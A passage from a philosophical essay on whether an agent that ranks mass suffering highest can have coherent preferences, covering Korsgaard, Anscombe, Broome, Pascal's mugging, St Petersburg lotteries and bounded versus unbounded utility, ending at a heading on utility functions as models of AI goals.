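Shemmer rejects the principle. Sobel says that following it serves the agent's concerns, but the two sides disagree about whether future concerns should count now. The fact that the future self is the same person does not settle this. A person has no reason to celebrate today a birthday she will have in ten years, even though it will be hers. And if she were going to lose all her intellectual interests and devote herself to making money, it is far from obvious that she should start saving for that life now.

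Even if Sobel is right, his principle connects a person's future reasons only to that same person's present ones. Caligula could satisfy it by caring about his own future, Tuesdays included. To show that his preferences are irrational, we would need a principle on which one person's reasons give another person reasons.

### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) starts from the fact that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. We answer by appealing to some conception of ourselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. But we need such conceptions only because we are reflective creatures who cannot act without reasons. She argues that anyone who treats anything as a reason must therefore value his own humanity, meaning his capacity for rational choice, and must then value it in other people.

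The same idea appears elsewhere in her work as a regress. Kahn illustrates it in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* with a decision to eat a piece of chocolate. According to Korsgaard, a rational agent takes whatever she pursues to be objectively good. Chocolate is not good in all circumstances, so something else must make it good, and the obvious candidate is that she wants it. But satisfying a want is not always good either, since someone with gout may crave red meat that will make him miserable. Satisfying the want must therefore contribute to her happiness, and on Korsgaard's Kantian view happiness is good only if the person deserves it, which requires a good will. A good will is the capacity for rational choice, properly exercised. The regress stops with this capacity, which the agent must regard as unconditionally good.

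Caligula and his victims all have the capacity for rational choice. If he values it in himself simply as that capacity, rather than as the capacity of an emperor, consistency requires him to respect it in them.

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, objected that an agent can coherently value his own humanity without valuing everyone's. Gibbard counts plans as inconsistent when nobody could carry them all out. Caligula's plans pass this test, because he can protect his own power of choice while destroying other people's. He can even accept a general rule that everyone should protect his or her own power of choice, since that rule requires his victims to resist him but doesn't require him to stop.

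Korsgaard answers that reasons are public. She compares them to the meanings of words, which, following Wittgenstein, she thinks cannot be private to one person. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you recognise that he is giving you a reason and cannot hear his words as mere noise.

One can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent should take her queen, and use that knowledge to prevent it. Caligula could understand his victims' reasons in the same way. Korsgaard needs to show that he would be misunderstanding them, and her comparison with language does not seem enough to show this.

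It is also unclear whether the argument protects animals that cannot reflect on their reasons, and a world of mass suffering might contain only such animals. Kahn discusses Korsgaard's attempt to extend the regress to them. She says that when we respect ourselves, part of what we value is our interest in avoiding suffering, which we have as sentient beings and not as rational ones. Consistency then requires us to respect the same interest in a sow on a factory farm. In a stronger version of the argument, we value the animal self for whom things can go well or badly, and every sentient animal has such a self.

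An obvious reply is that one values one's animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who said this would be lying or self-deceived. If you were about to lose your reason and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, could you honestly say that it should not matter?

Kahn thinks people could. He teaches a thought experiment by Bernard Williams in which someone will erase your memories and then torture you, and he reports that only a handful of his students think they should be afraid. This evidence is informal and concerns losing memory rather than reason, but it makes the charge of lying harder to sustain. Kahn concludes that Korsgaard has shown only that you must either value sentient nature wherever it occurs or value it in yourself as the nature of a rational being. Caligula can escape the argument more simply by valuing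 his own freedom from pain because it is his.

Some agents would not need an escape. An agent that cannot suffer has no interest in avoiding its own suffering that it could extend to others, and one that chooses S without regarding it as good rejects the regress at its first step. Korsgaard would deny that the second kind of agent could be rational, but her denial depends on a claim about what it takes to pursue something at all.

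### Anscombe on what can be wanted

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that some wants are unintelligible. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. We ask whether he likes the smell, or whether it reminds him of somewhere, and he says no, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks that at this point we no longer understand him, and that it doesn't help if he replies that, according to philosophers, people can want anything.

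*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes two requirements from her book. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that good must really be "one of the many forms of good", though he may be mistaken about whether the object has it. A man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rheumatism is intelligible even if it won't, because health really is a form of good. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* discusses the related claim that a series of "Why do you want that?" questions must end with an answer that presents the thing as desirable. For instance, once someone says that an activity is pleasant, it seems odd to ask why he wants pleasure.

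We can ask an agent that values mass suffering Anscombe's question, "What is good about it?" The answer "That people suffer" would be like the man's answer about the mud. But Caligula could say that he enjoys watching, that it proves his power, or that his victims deserve it. Enjoyment, power and justice are all things people intelligibly want, and he can want them to a monstrous degree.

Anscombe recognized that an abhorrent aim can be intelligible. She discusses Satan's line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", and does not dismiss it as nonsense, because Satan can say what is good about making evil his good, namely that his will remains free and does not submit. In another of her examples, a Nazi about to die sets up a mortar to kill Jewish children and says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. She treats this answer as bringing the questions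 about his reasons to an end, because we understand what he sees in the act.

Her requirement therefore applies to an unusual agent, one that wants suffering for its own sake and sees nothing to be said for it. It applies equally to an agent that wants as much steel as possible but has no use for steel. Both wants are puzzling because they have no apparent point, even though only the first is cruel.

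Critics of Anscombe deny that people must see something good in what they want. David Velleman, in "The Guise of the Good" (1992), complained that a Satan who pursues evil because he sees some good in it is a rather sappy Satan. A real Satan, he thought, would want things because they were bad. Most people have at some time wanted to smash something or hurt someone they loved while seeing nothing good in it. Anscombe's defenders can usually suggest a hidden good, such as relief or revenge, but the more freely they do so, the fewer wants her requirement excludes.

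How much this claim excludes also depends on what kind of truth it is. *All for the Good* (Oderberg 2015) notes that philosophers dispute whether it is a truth about the concept of agency, a metaphysical truth, or a deep-rooted fact about human nature. If it is only a fact about humans, it might not hold for other agents. If it is a conceptual truth, we might have to stop saying that the agent "wants" suffering, but the agent would still choose the same lotteries.

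Oderberg takes the metaphysical option. He defines the good for a living thing as the fulfilment of its natural tendencies, so growth is good for a plant and knowledge for a human being. He can therefore say that Caligula is mistaken about what fulfils a human being, but it is less clear what he could say about a creature whose nature directed it towards the suffering of others. On his definition, fulfilling that tendency would seem to be good for the creature, and its desire would meet Anscombe's requirement.

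### Interpreting an agent's choices

Donald Davidson and David Lewis approached strange desires from the position of an observer, who sees what someone does and has to infer the beliefs and desires behind it. Many different combinations of beliefs and desires would explain the same behavior.

Suppose a prison guard gives water to a thirsty prisoner. He may want to relieve the prisoner's thirst and think water will probably do so. Let relief have a utility of 1, pain −1 and doing nothing 0, and suppose he is 90% confident that the water will soothe rather than burn. The expected utility of giving it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Now reverse the utilities of relief and pain, so that he wants the prisoner in pain, and suppose he is only 10% confident that the water will soothe. The expected utility is again 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. The humane guard and the deluded sadist make the same choice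 and have equally strong grounds for it.

Nobody would accept the second explanation without further evidence. Davidson thought this is not only from caution, but because we could not identify someone's attitudes at all without finding a good deal of agreement with him. In "Mental Events" (1970), he says that to make sense of a person we look for a theory on which he is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own lights. Lewis likewise held that the correct interpretation is the one that gives an agent reasonable beliefs and desires, other things being equal.

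This principle of charity only settles cases where a sensible interpretation fits the behaviour as well as a bizarre one. Suppose the guard heats the water until it scalds, checks that the prisoner can still feel it, and tries something else when the prisoner faints. To keep the humane interpretation, we would have to say that the guard mistakes screams for signs of comfort, so charity towards his beliefs now favours concluding that he is cruel.

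Davidson makes the more ambitious claim that interpreting someone requires broad agreement with them. Caligula meets this requirement because he agrees with us about almost everything. He knows where his victims are, what will hurt them and how long they can survive. He may also like music and dislike the cold. His disagreement with us about the value of other people's suffering, however terrible, leaves this broad agreement intact.

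In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis similarly distinguished attitudes that are merely wicked or short-sighted from those that are utterly unintelligible, such as Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud. Placing a very high value on suffering could fall into either category, but being abhorrent does not make it unintelligible.

These constraints on interpretation would matter more if utilities were just ordinary desires expressed mathematically. Mongin (2018) attributes to Lewis the thesis that decision theory is simply a formal statement of folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Mongin rejects this as too simple. If he is right, a utility function might accurately describe an agent's choices even when we could no longer make sense of them using our everyday notion of desire.

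### Broome on dividing outcomes

John Broome's argument begins with the axioms themselves, whereas the previous arguments add something to them. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993), he argues that the axioms rule out nothing until we decide which differences between outcomes matter. He thinks this makes the moderate Humean position, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another, unstable.

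His example is a man called Maurice, described in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018). Maurice would rather stay at home (H) than visit Rome (R), and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering (M). But between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a cycle: H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore thinks that there are two ways of staying at home. If Hr means staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and Hm means staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, his preferences are

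Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm.

The cycle has disappeared, which seems reasonable. Mamou mentions a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one out of politeness, which is not irrational.

The trouble is that anyone can do what Maurice did, including the candidate who preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Let her label each contract with the one she turned down or might have taken instead, so that AB is contract A when the alternative was B. Her preferences become AB ≻ BA, BC ≻ CB and CA ≻ AC. No labelled contract appears in more than one of these comparisons, so they cannot conflict, and one consistent ranking is

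AB ≻ BA ≻ BC ≻ CB ≻ CA ≻ AC.

Giving these outcomes the utilities 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 produces a utility function that fits every choice she made. The same method can fit any pattern of choices between pairs of options. It also removes apparent violations of independence if we distinguish "winning nothing after turning down a certain million" from simply winning nothing. Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" Taken far enough, the method leads to utility functions over whole histories, which can fit any behaviour.

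Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the strategy of redescribing outcomes in three well-known groups of counterexamples to the axioms. One of the main defects they find in it is logical triviality. In response, Schwarz suggests keeping the simple rule of maximising expected utility and putting the constraints on the utility function.

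Broome offers two possible restrictions. The first, which is close to Gustafsson's rule, counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets Maurice divide outcomes as finely as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between Hr and Hm unless something about them justifies a preference. Both make some preferences irrational even when they are consistent with everything else the person prefers. A Humean cannot accept this, so Broome concludes that Humeans must either give up their position or admit that rationality places no constraint on which options people choose.

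The preferences of Parfit's man are no longer coherent once we add Broome's restriction on outcomes. Let T be severe pain on Tuesday, W the same pain on Wednesday, and w mild pain on Wednesday. He prefers T to w, because he does not care about pain on Tuesdays, and w to W, because he does care about pain on Wednesdays. By transitivity, he prefers T to W. But if the day of the week cannot justify a preference, rationality requires him to be indifferent between T and W.

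Broome's restriction does not rule out Caligula's preference. The difference in suffering between S and F is plainly relevant, and the restriction doesn't determine which of the two he should prefer. It would rule out his preference only if he cared about something irrelevant, such as whether his victims' names began with a vowel. To exclude sadism as well, Broome would need a further principle that suffering can justify a preference only for less of it. He gives no reason to accept such a principle, though he does remove one objection to it, since a defender of the axioms can no longer claim that rationality never judges the content of preferences.

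A Humean might also resist the argument. James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we ask Maurice whether he would prefer Hr (staying at home when Rome was the alternative) to mountaineering, although he could never face that choice. If he would, he cares about what he is turning down, and his preferences are rational. They are not rational if he hadn't noticed the cycle or didn't care about the difference. Maurice's own preferences determine whether they are rational, so Dreier needs no list of differences that people may care about.

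Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong results in similar cases. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for her the special connection is between Rome and home. She loves skiing more than staying in, and Rome more than skiing, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would probably still prefer mountaineering to Hr, so she fails the test, though she seems no less reasonable than Maurice. Dreier could ask her about Rome as well, and about every other combination, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must check so many impossible choices before they count as rational.

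Mamou's own solution is that decision theory always presupposes a description containing everything relevant to the agent. The axioms apply to that description and don't determine whether the agent ought to care about the things in it. This preserves moderate Humeanism, but it means we cannot show that anyone's preferences are cyclic until we know what she cares about. An agent who cared about every rejected alternative would never violate transitivity. The Tuesday man would be coherent again, because the day of the week is relevant to him. Caligula is coherent on Mamou's account for the same reason, and on Broome's because suffering is a difference that anyone may care about.

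## The view that only the size of a value is limited

Someone can accept that an agent may value anything, and may even rank mass suffering first, but still require its utility function to be bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers. The agent with u(S) = 1000 meets this requirement, because any function on a finite list of outcomes has a highest and a lowest value. The requirement rules out agents whose values rise without limit, such as one that counts each extra victim for as much as the last.

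### Remote chances of enormous numbers

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of victims. It can choose either a million victims for certain or a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁰ victims and otherwise none. The certain option has an expected utility of 10⁶, and the gamble has an expected utility of 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 10⁸. The agent therefore takes the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with no victims. The example involves only three outcomes, so the representation theorem guarantees that these preferences are coherent.

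The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced a case of this kind in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your money and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people. You don't believe him. But if every death counts equally, refusing has the worse expected outcome unless you think the probability that he will carry out his threat is astronomically small.

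An agent that likes suffering is open to the same trick. Someone who wanted to free its million prisoners could promise it 10²⁰ victims in exchange, and the agent would agree if it thought the promise had more than a one in 10¹⁴ chance of being kept. If the agent is more sceptical than that, the person can promise 10⁴⁰ victims instead, which lowers the threshold to one in 10³⁴ and takes no more effort.

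This is not a money pump, because the agent gets a chance it values more than the prisoners. The problem seems to be that its choices depend mainly on stories it is almost sure are false, and hardly at all on the victims it could actually have.

One response is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, point out that the result then depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. We can describe a year of happy life as one certain outcome or as a trillion slightly different outcomes, each improbable enough to ignore.

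They also show why it is hard to avoid long shots altogether. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

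Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it favours bets like the last ticket. For any payoff and any probability, however tiny, such a theory prefers some larger finite payoff at that probability to the first payoff for certain. They call a theory *timid* if, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny transitivity. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless about a good if the value it gives that good has no upper limit, and timid if there is a limit. The good could be years of happy life or numbers of victims.

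### Lotteries without a finite expected value

The gamble on 10²⁰ victims at least has a finite expected utility. If values are unbounded, some lotteries don't. The St Petersburg lottery began as an eighteenth-century puzzle about money, but we can restate it in utilities. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the agent gets an outcome with utility 2ⁿ, which here means 2ⁿ victims. The expected utility is

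½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

and this sum grows past every finite number. With a bounded utility function, nobody could set up the lottery, because there would be no outcomes valuable enough to serve as the later prizes.

The four axioms do not determine what an agent should do when offered this lottery, because the representation theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* constructs an agent that satisfies the axioms and maximises expected utility over all finite lotteries, but gives an infinite lottery a value unrelated to the utilities of its prizes. An agent with unbounded utilities can therefore be coherent in the narrow sense of satisfying the axioms. To rule out such an agent, we need a further principle about infinite lotteries.

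Beckstead and Thomas discuss the plausible principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other could have. Suppose we cap the prizes in the St Petersburg lottery at 2ⁿ victims. The capped lottery has an expected utility of n + 1, so the agent prefers it to n victims for certain, and the full lottery is at least as good as the capped one. This holds for every n, so the agent prefers the full lottery to every number of victims it could yield. The principle then implies that the agent should prefer the lottery to itself.

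The agent will therefore always trade a known result for a new ticket. Suppose someone tosses the coin and seals the result in an envelope, and the agent opens it and finds 1,024 victims. It would give them up and pay a fee for a new ticket, and it would have done the same whatever number it had found. It ends up with the same kind of ticket it started with, but has lost the fee. This resembles the dean's trick with the contracts, except that the trader must be able to supply any number of victims, which no real trader could.

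Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found another problem with this view in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They use one extra coin toss to define two variants of the St Petersburg lottery, Z.

| Extra coin | Z | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| Tails | 2ⁿ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

All three lotteries pay 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. However the coins land, X₁ and X₂ together pay exactly 2 more than two copies of Z. If an agent were indifferent among the three lotteries, as their identical odds and prizes seem to require, it would put no value on swapping one copy of Z for X₁ and another for X₂, even though the two swaps together are certain to gain 2. Seidenfeld and his co-authors use a theory by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which an agent sets prices for gambles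 and the price of a combination of gambles is the sum of their prices. In that theory, the agent has to distinguish between lotteries with identical odds and prizes.

### A contradiction without utilities

Similar problems arise without infinite sums. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a proof that doesn't use utilities or assume that preferences are complete or transitive. It shows that the following three conditions are inconsistent.

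*Antisymmetry.* The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.

*Unbounded values.* There is an endless series of outcomes O₀, O₁, O₂, …, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that, for every n, the agent prefers a coin toss between O₀ and Oₙ₊₁ to Oₙ for certain. For the agent that counts victims, the outcomes could be 0, 1, 3, 9, 27, … victims.

*Dominance.* If we replace every prize in a lottery with something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new lottery. The lottery may have infinitely many prizes.

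Now consider the lottery

L = ½O₀ + ¼O₁ + ⅛O₂ + (1/16)O₃ + …

If we replace each prize in L with the coin toss that the agent prefers to it, then by dominance the agent prefers the new lottery to L. Every coin toss has a ½ chance of yielding O₀, so the new lottery has a ½ chance of O₀. Only the coin toss that replaced O₀ can yield O₁. The agent gets that toss with probability ½, and it yields O₁ half the time, so the chance of O₁ is ¼. By the same reasoning, the chance of O₂ is ⅛, the chance of O₃ is 1/16, and so on. These are the chances in L, so the new lottery is L. The agent therefore prefers L to L, which antisymmetry forbids.

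Independence and transitivity imply dominance for lotteries with finitely many prizes, since we can replace the prizes one at a time. A defender of unbounded values can therefore accept the four axioms and reject dominance only for lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

Christiano's stronger result makes this harder to accept. It concerns agents whose values are unbounded in both directions. Suppose an agent likes victims and dislikes flourishing people just as much, and compare everything with an empty world at 0. A lottery offers it outcomes with these utilities:

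| Probability | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | −3 | 9 | −27 | 81 | … |
| Probability × utility | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.125 | −1.6875 | 2.53125 | … |

If we group the prizes in pairs from the start, the pairs contribute −0.25, −0.5625 and so on. Every pair is worse than the empty world, so the whole lottery should be worse too. But we can also set the first prize aside and pair up the rest. The first prize then contributes 0.5, and the pairs contribute 0.375, 0.84375 and so on. Every part is better than the empty world, so the whole lottery should be better too. The only form of dominance this argument needs is that if every lottery in a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse.

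Christiano thought the easiest way out was to give up unbounded values. For someone unwilling to do that, he suggested giving up probabilities as a description of uncertainty, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

The leading theory of rational choice that derives probabilities from preferences already excludes unbounded values. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities from seven postulates. As Seidenfeld and his co-authors explain, the first six cover only acts with finitely many possible consequences and allow unbounded utility. Adding the seventh extends the theory to other acts but forces utility to be bounded. Roughly, the seventh requires that if you prefer one act to every possible consequence of another, you find the first act at least as good as the second.

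The St Petersburg lottery and a variant of it show why this implies a bound. The variant uses the same tosses and has the same payoffs, except that it pays 3 instead of 2 when the first toss lands heads. Each lottery is better than every possible result of the other, so by the seventh postulate each is at least as good as the other, and the agent is indifferent. But the variant sometimes pays more and never pays less, so by Savage's other postulates the agent must prefer it, a contradiction that only a bound on utility prevents.

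None of these arguments depends on what the outcomes are. Christiano's proof, for example, works unchanged if O₁, O₂ and O₃ are numbers of people saved. As Beckstead and Thomas note, total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, places no upper limit on the value of creating good lives. So anyone who calls an unlimited love of suffering incoherent on these grounds must also call total utilitarianism incoherent.

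### Ways to keep unbounded values

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, replied to Christiano that the problem comes from combining a utility function with certain probabilities. An agent can have unbounded values without trouble if it regards extreme outcomes as unlikely enough. Suppose the chance of exactly n victims is 2⁻ⁿ and each victim counts for 1. The number of victims has no upper limit, but the expected utility is only 2. If we admit only lotteries with finite expected utilities, we exclude the St Petersburg lottery and Christiano's L. Any mixture of two admitted lotteries is also admitted, and the usual proof that expected utility satisfies the four axioms still works.

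But an agent cannot choose which lotteries it faces. Its probabilities should depend on its evidence, not on which sums converge. Christiano thought that our uncertainty about how many people the universe contains might already resemble a St Petersburg lottery.

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) made this worry precise for an agent that doesn't know which rule governs its environment and gives some probability to every computable rule that fits its observations. The standard way of assigning these probabilities, called algorithmic probability, gives higher probability to rules that can be described by shorter computer programs. De Blanc proved that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

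The proof relies on short programs being able to produce enormous numbers. As n increases, the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs repeatedly overtakes every function that a computer could calculate. The agent's probabilities for the corresponding rules cannot shrink that fast, because a computable function sets a minimum for them. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in size for infinitely many rules, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. The sum fails to converge for every action whose result the agent hasn't already observed, even if nobody offers the agent a strange lottery.

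De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any computable policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no limit in either direction, the expected utility is undefined. De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this result: a bounded utility function, an uncomputable one, a narrower range of hypotheses, or a utility function that depends on something other than the agent's perceptions. He admits that his assumption that utility depends on perceptions is questionable, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. An agent of this kind that valued suffering would want to perceive it, whether or not anyone suffered.

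More recent work on such agents also leads to bounded values. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, so that it can pursue many goals besides reward. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that the utilities of two histories must converge as the histories agree for longer. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, this implies a bound. If the function were unbounded, we could choose an action and perception at every step that left it unbounded over the remaining continuations, and continuity would fail at the infinite history these choices produced.

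A bound on value does not by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. In one example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and collecting it at step t yields 1 − 1/t. The reward never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step always increases it, and never collecting it yields nothing.

Another way to keep unbounded values is to make high stakes improbable by rule. If the agent gives at most a 1/N chance to any claim that its choice will affect N people, a claim about 10²⁰ victims adds at most one expected victim, and so does a claim about 10⁴⁰. The rule has some appeal because few people can be in a position where their choice affects N others. But the St Petersburg lottery gives a prize of 2ⁿ a probability of 1/2ⁿ and still has infinite expected value, so the penalty would have to be steeper. Christiano also objected that stakes can be enormous without anyone having unusual power. In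 a universe with N people who all reason alike, each makes an ordinary decision, but they all decide the same way.

The remaining option is to weaken dominance. One could keep the rule that a lottery is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. This rule handles some infinite cases well, such as favouring a St Petersburg lottery that always pays one extra unit over the standard version, although both have infinite expected utility. But it leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked, and it doesn't stop the agent from exchanging every envelope it opens for a fresh ticket.

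### Infinite and lexical values

An agent might instead value mass suffering so highly that no amount or probability of anything else could outweigh it. Suppose it prefers S, the world of mass suffering, to the empty world E, and E to the flourishing world F. It compares lotteries first by their chance of S, and considers E and F only to break ties. This is called a lexical preference because dictionaries order words in a similar way, by the first letter and then by the second.

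Such an agent violates continuity, because it finds no gamble between S and F exactly as good as E. The agent prefers the gamble to E if it has any chance of S, and otherwise the gamble is just F, which the agent ranks below E. The agent still satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so it violates only the axiom for which Gustafsson found no full money-pump argument.

Setting u(S) = ∞ would not represent the lexical agent's preferences. The agent prefers a 99% chance of S to a 1% chance, but both would have infinite expected utility, so the utility function would rank them equally.

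A lexical agent and an agent that gives S a very high finite value can choose differently when two lotteries have almost the same chance of S. Suppose the first lottery has a 30.0001% chance of S and otherwise yields F, and the second has a 30% chance of S and otherwise yields E. With u(S) = 1000, u(E) = 1 and u(F) = 0, the expected utilities are 300.001 and 300.7, so the finite agent chooses the second. The lexical agent chooses the first, and would still do so if the difference in the chance of S were a billion times smaller. Its preference between E and F matters only when the two chances of S are exactly equal. The same would be true of a humane agent that thought nothing could compensate for the slightest extra risk of S.

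Beckstead and Thomas consider how often the chances of an infinite payoff would be exactly equal. In a mundane choice, such as whether to buy cake or ice cream, there may be no reason to think that either option makes an infinite payoff more likely, so ordinary considerations can decide. Other choices can't be settled this way. For example, our descendants might be almost certain that infinite value is impossible, but have to divide their resources between building a utopia and researching ways to achieve infinite value anyway. If any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite payoff, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and continue until they are completely certain that it will fail.

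Not everyone thinks breaking continuity is irrational. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, describes a patient who will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will lead either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. Continuity implies that she would refuse the operation if the chance of success were small enough. Lehmann argues that we cannot dismiss her as irrational if she would accept it at any chance above zero, however small.

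He also distinguishes infinite values from unbounded ones. The economist Robert Aumann had argued for bounded utility because otherwise some prize would be so good that you should give up a long and happy life for a gamble that gives you a tiny chance of the prize and otherwise kills you. Aumann found this unreasonable. But his argument does not affect someone who gives the long and happy life itself infinite value and thinks nothing is better. An agent could likewise treat S as the best outcome and place it infinitely far above everything else.

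Lehmann's theory goes further than a lexical ranking. In his theory, one outcome *overrides* another if, in any gamble between the two, the agent doesn't care whether something worse replaces the lesser outcome. If S overrode E, the agent would be indifferent between a 10% chance of S with E otherwise and a 10% chance of S with F otherwise. Its preference for E over F would not break the tie, as it would under a lexical ranking. This violates independence as well as continuity.

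### A bounded taste for suffering

An agent can avoid all these difficulties and still prefer more suffering to less without end. Let its utility be

u = 1 − 2^(−s),

where s is the number of sufferers in billions.

| Sufferers (billions) | Utility | Added by the last billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.99902 | 0.00098 |
| 11 | 0.99951 | 0.00049 |

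Each additional billion sufferers adds half as much utility as the billion before, so utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent always ranks the world with more sufferers higher, but the eleventh billion adds only about 0.0005.

This agent is hard to mug. A million sufferers for certain have a utility of about 0.0007, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of any number, however large, is worth less than 0.000000000001. A stranger could get the agent to give up the million only by convincing it that his promise had at least a 0.07% chance of being true, and naming a larger number would not help him. The agent's expected utility also always exists, since no lottery can be worth more than 1.

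The bound also doesn't stop suffering from having a very high value. Suppose the agent also likes music, but all the music in the world could add at most 0.000001 to its utility. The first billion sufferers are then worth at least 500,000 times as much to it as all the music. The bound excludes endless growth, but we could still make this ratio as large as we liked by lowering the value of music.

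Beckstead and Thomas argue that bounded values have serious problems of their own. One is that they make an agent extremely cautious near the limit. Suppose the agent can have ten billion sufferers for certain, or a 99.9% chance of a trillion and otherwise none. The certain option is worth 0.99902 and the gamble just under 0.999, so the agent refuses the gamble. It would also refuse if the trillion were replaced by any larger number, even though it likes suffering and the risk of getting none is only one in a thousand.

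They also argue, in terms of saving lives, that some of these refusals are mistaken. Suppose we have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Now suppose we could save 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where the rescue would have worked, it saves only 999. That seems much better. Next, we could save 100,000, or 998 in that same 1% of cases. Each step multiplies the usual number saved by ten, and saves one fewer person in the 1% of cases. After a thousand steps, there is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number, and otherwise we save no one. If every step is an improvement, this is better than the 10% chance of saving 1,000. An agent with a low enough limit on the value of lives saved has to deny this, so it has to reject at least one of the steps.

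Another problem is that distant events can affect what an agent should do on Earth. If ten billion people are already suffering in another galaxy, a further billion suffering on Earth adds about 0.0005 to the agent's utility instead of 0.5. The agent will therefore give up about a thousandth as much music for them, although nothing on Earth has changed. Beckstead and Thomas find the benevolent version just as strange, since it would be absurd to say that helping a billion very poor people hardly mattered because life was going wonderfully in other galaxies.

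An agent with bounded values can still favour long shots. Suppose the agent is nearly sure that ten billion people suffered in the past, but thinks historians might have invented them all. It can choose to add a billion sufferers only if the records are true, which would add about 0.0005 in value, or only if they are false, which would add 0.5. It chooses the second option if it thinks the chance that the records are false is more than about 0.1%. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case about a utopia, in which a bounded theory can favour helping a few people if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true over helping everyone if it is false.

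If we reverse the sign of u, we get a humane agent that always prefers fewer sufferers but thinks the eleventh billion only about a thousandth as bad as the first. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on the badness of suffering is, if anything, harder to defend than a limit on the value of good things. In their example, we choose between two options before a coin is tossed. On heads, an enormous number of people suffer for a year under the first option, and 10⁸⁰ people do under the second. On tails, one person has one enjoyable day under the first option and two under the second. If the badness of the smaller group's suffering is already close enough to the limit, the second option is better on a bounded theory, because the extra enjoyable day counts for more than all the additional suffering.

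## The view that utility functions are a poor model of AI goals

Some AI researchers and philosophers accept that a utility function can coherently rank mass suffering first, but doubt that we can learn much about machines from this. One reason is that we can fit a utility function to anything a machine does, whether or not it has goals. Another is that even a very capable machine might not satisfy the axioms.

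### A utility function for any behaviour

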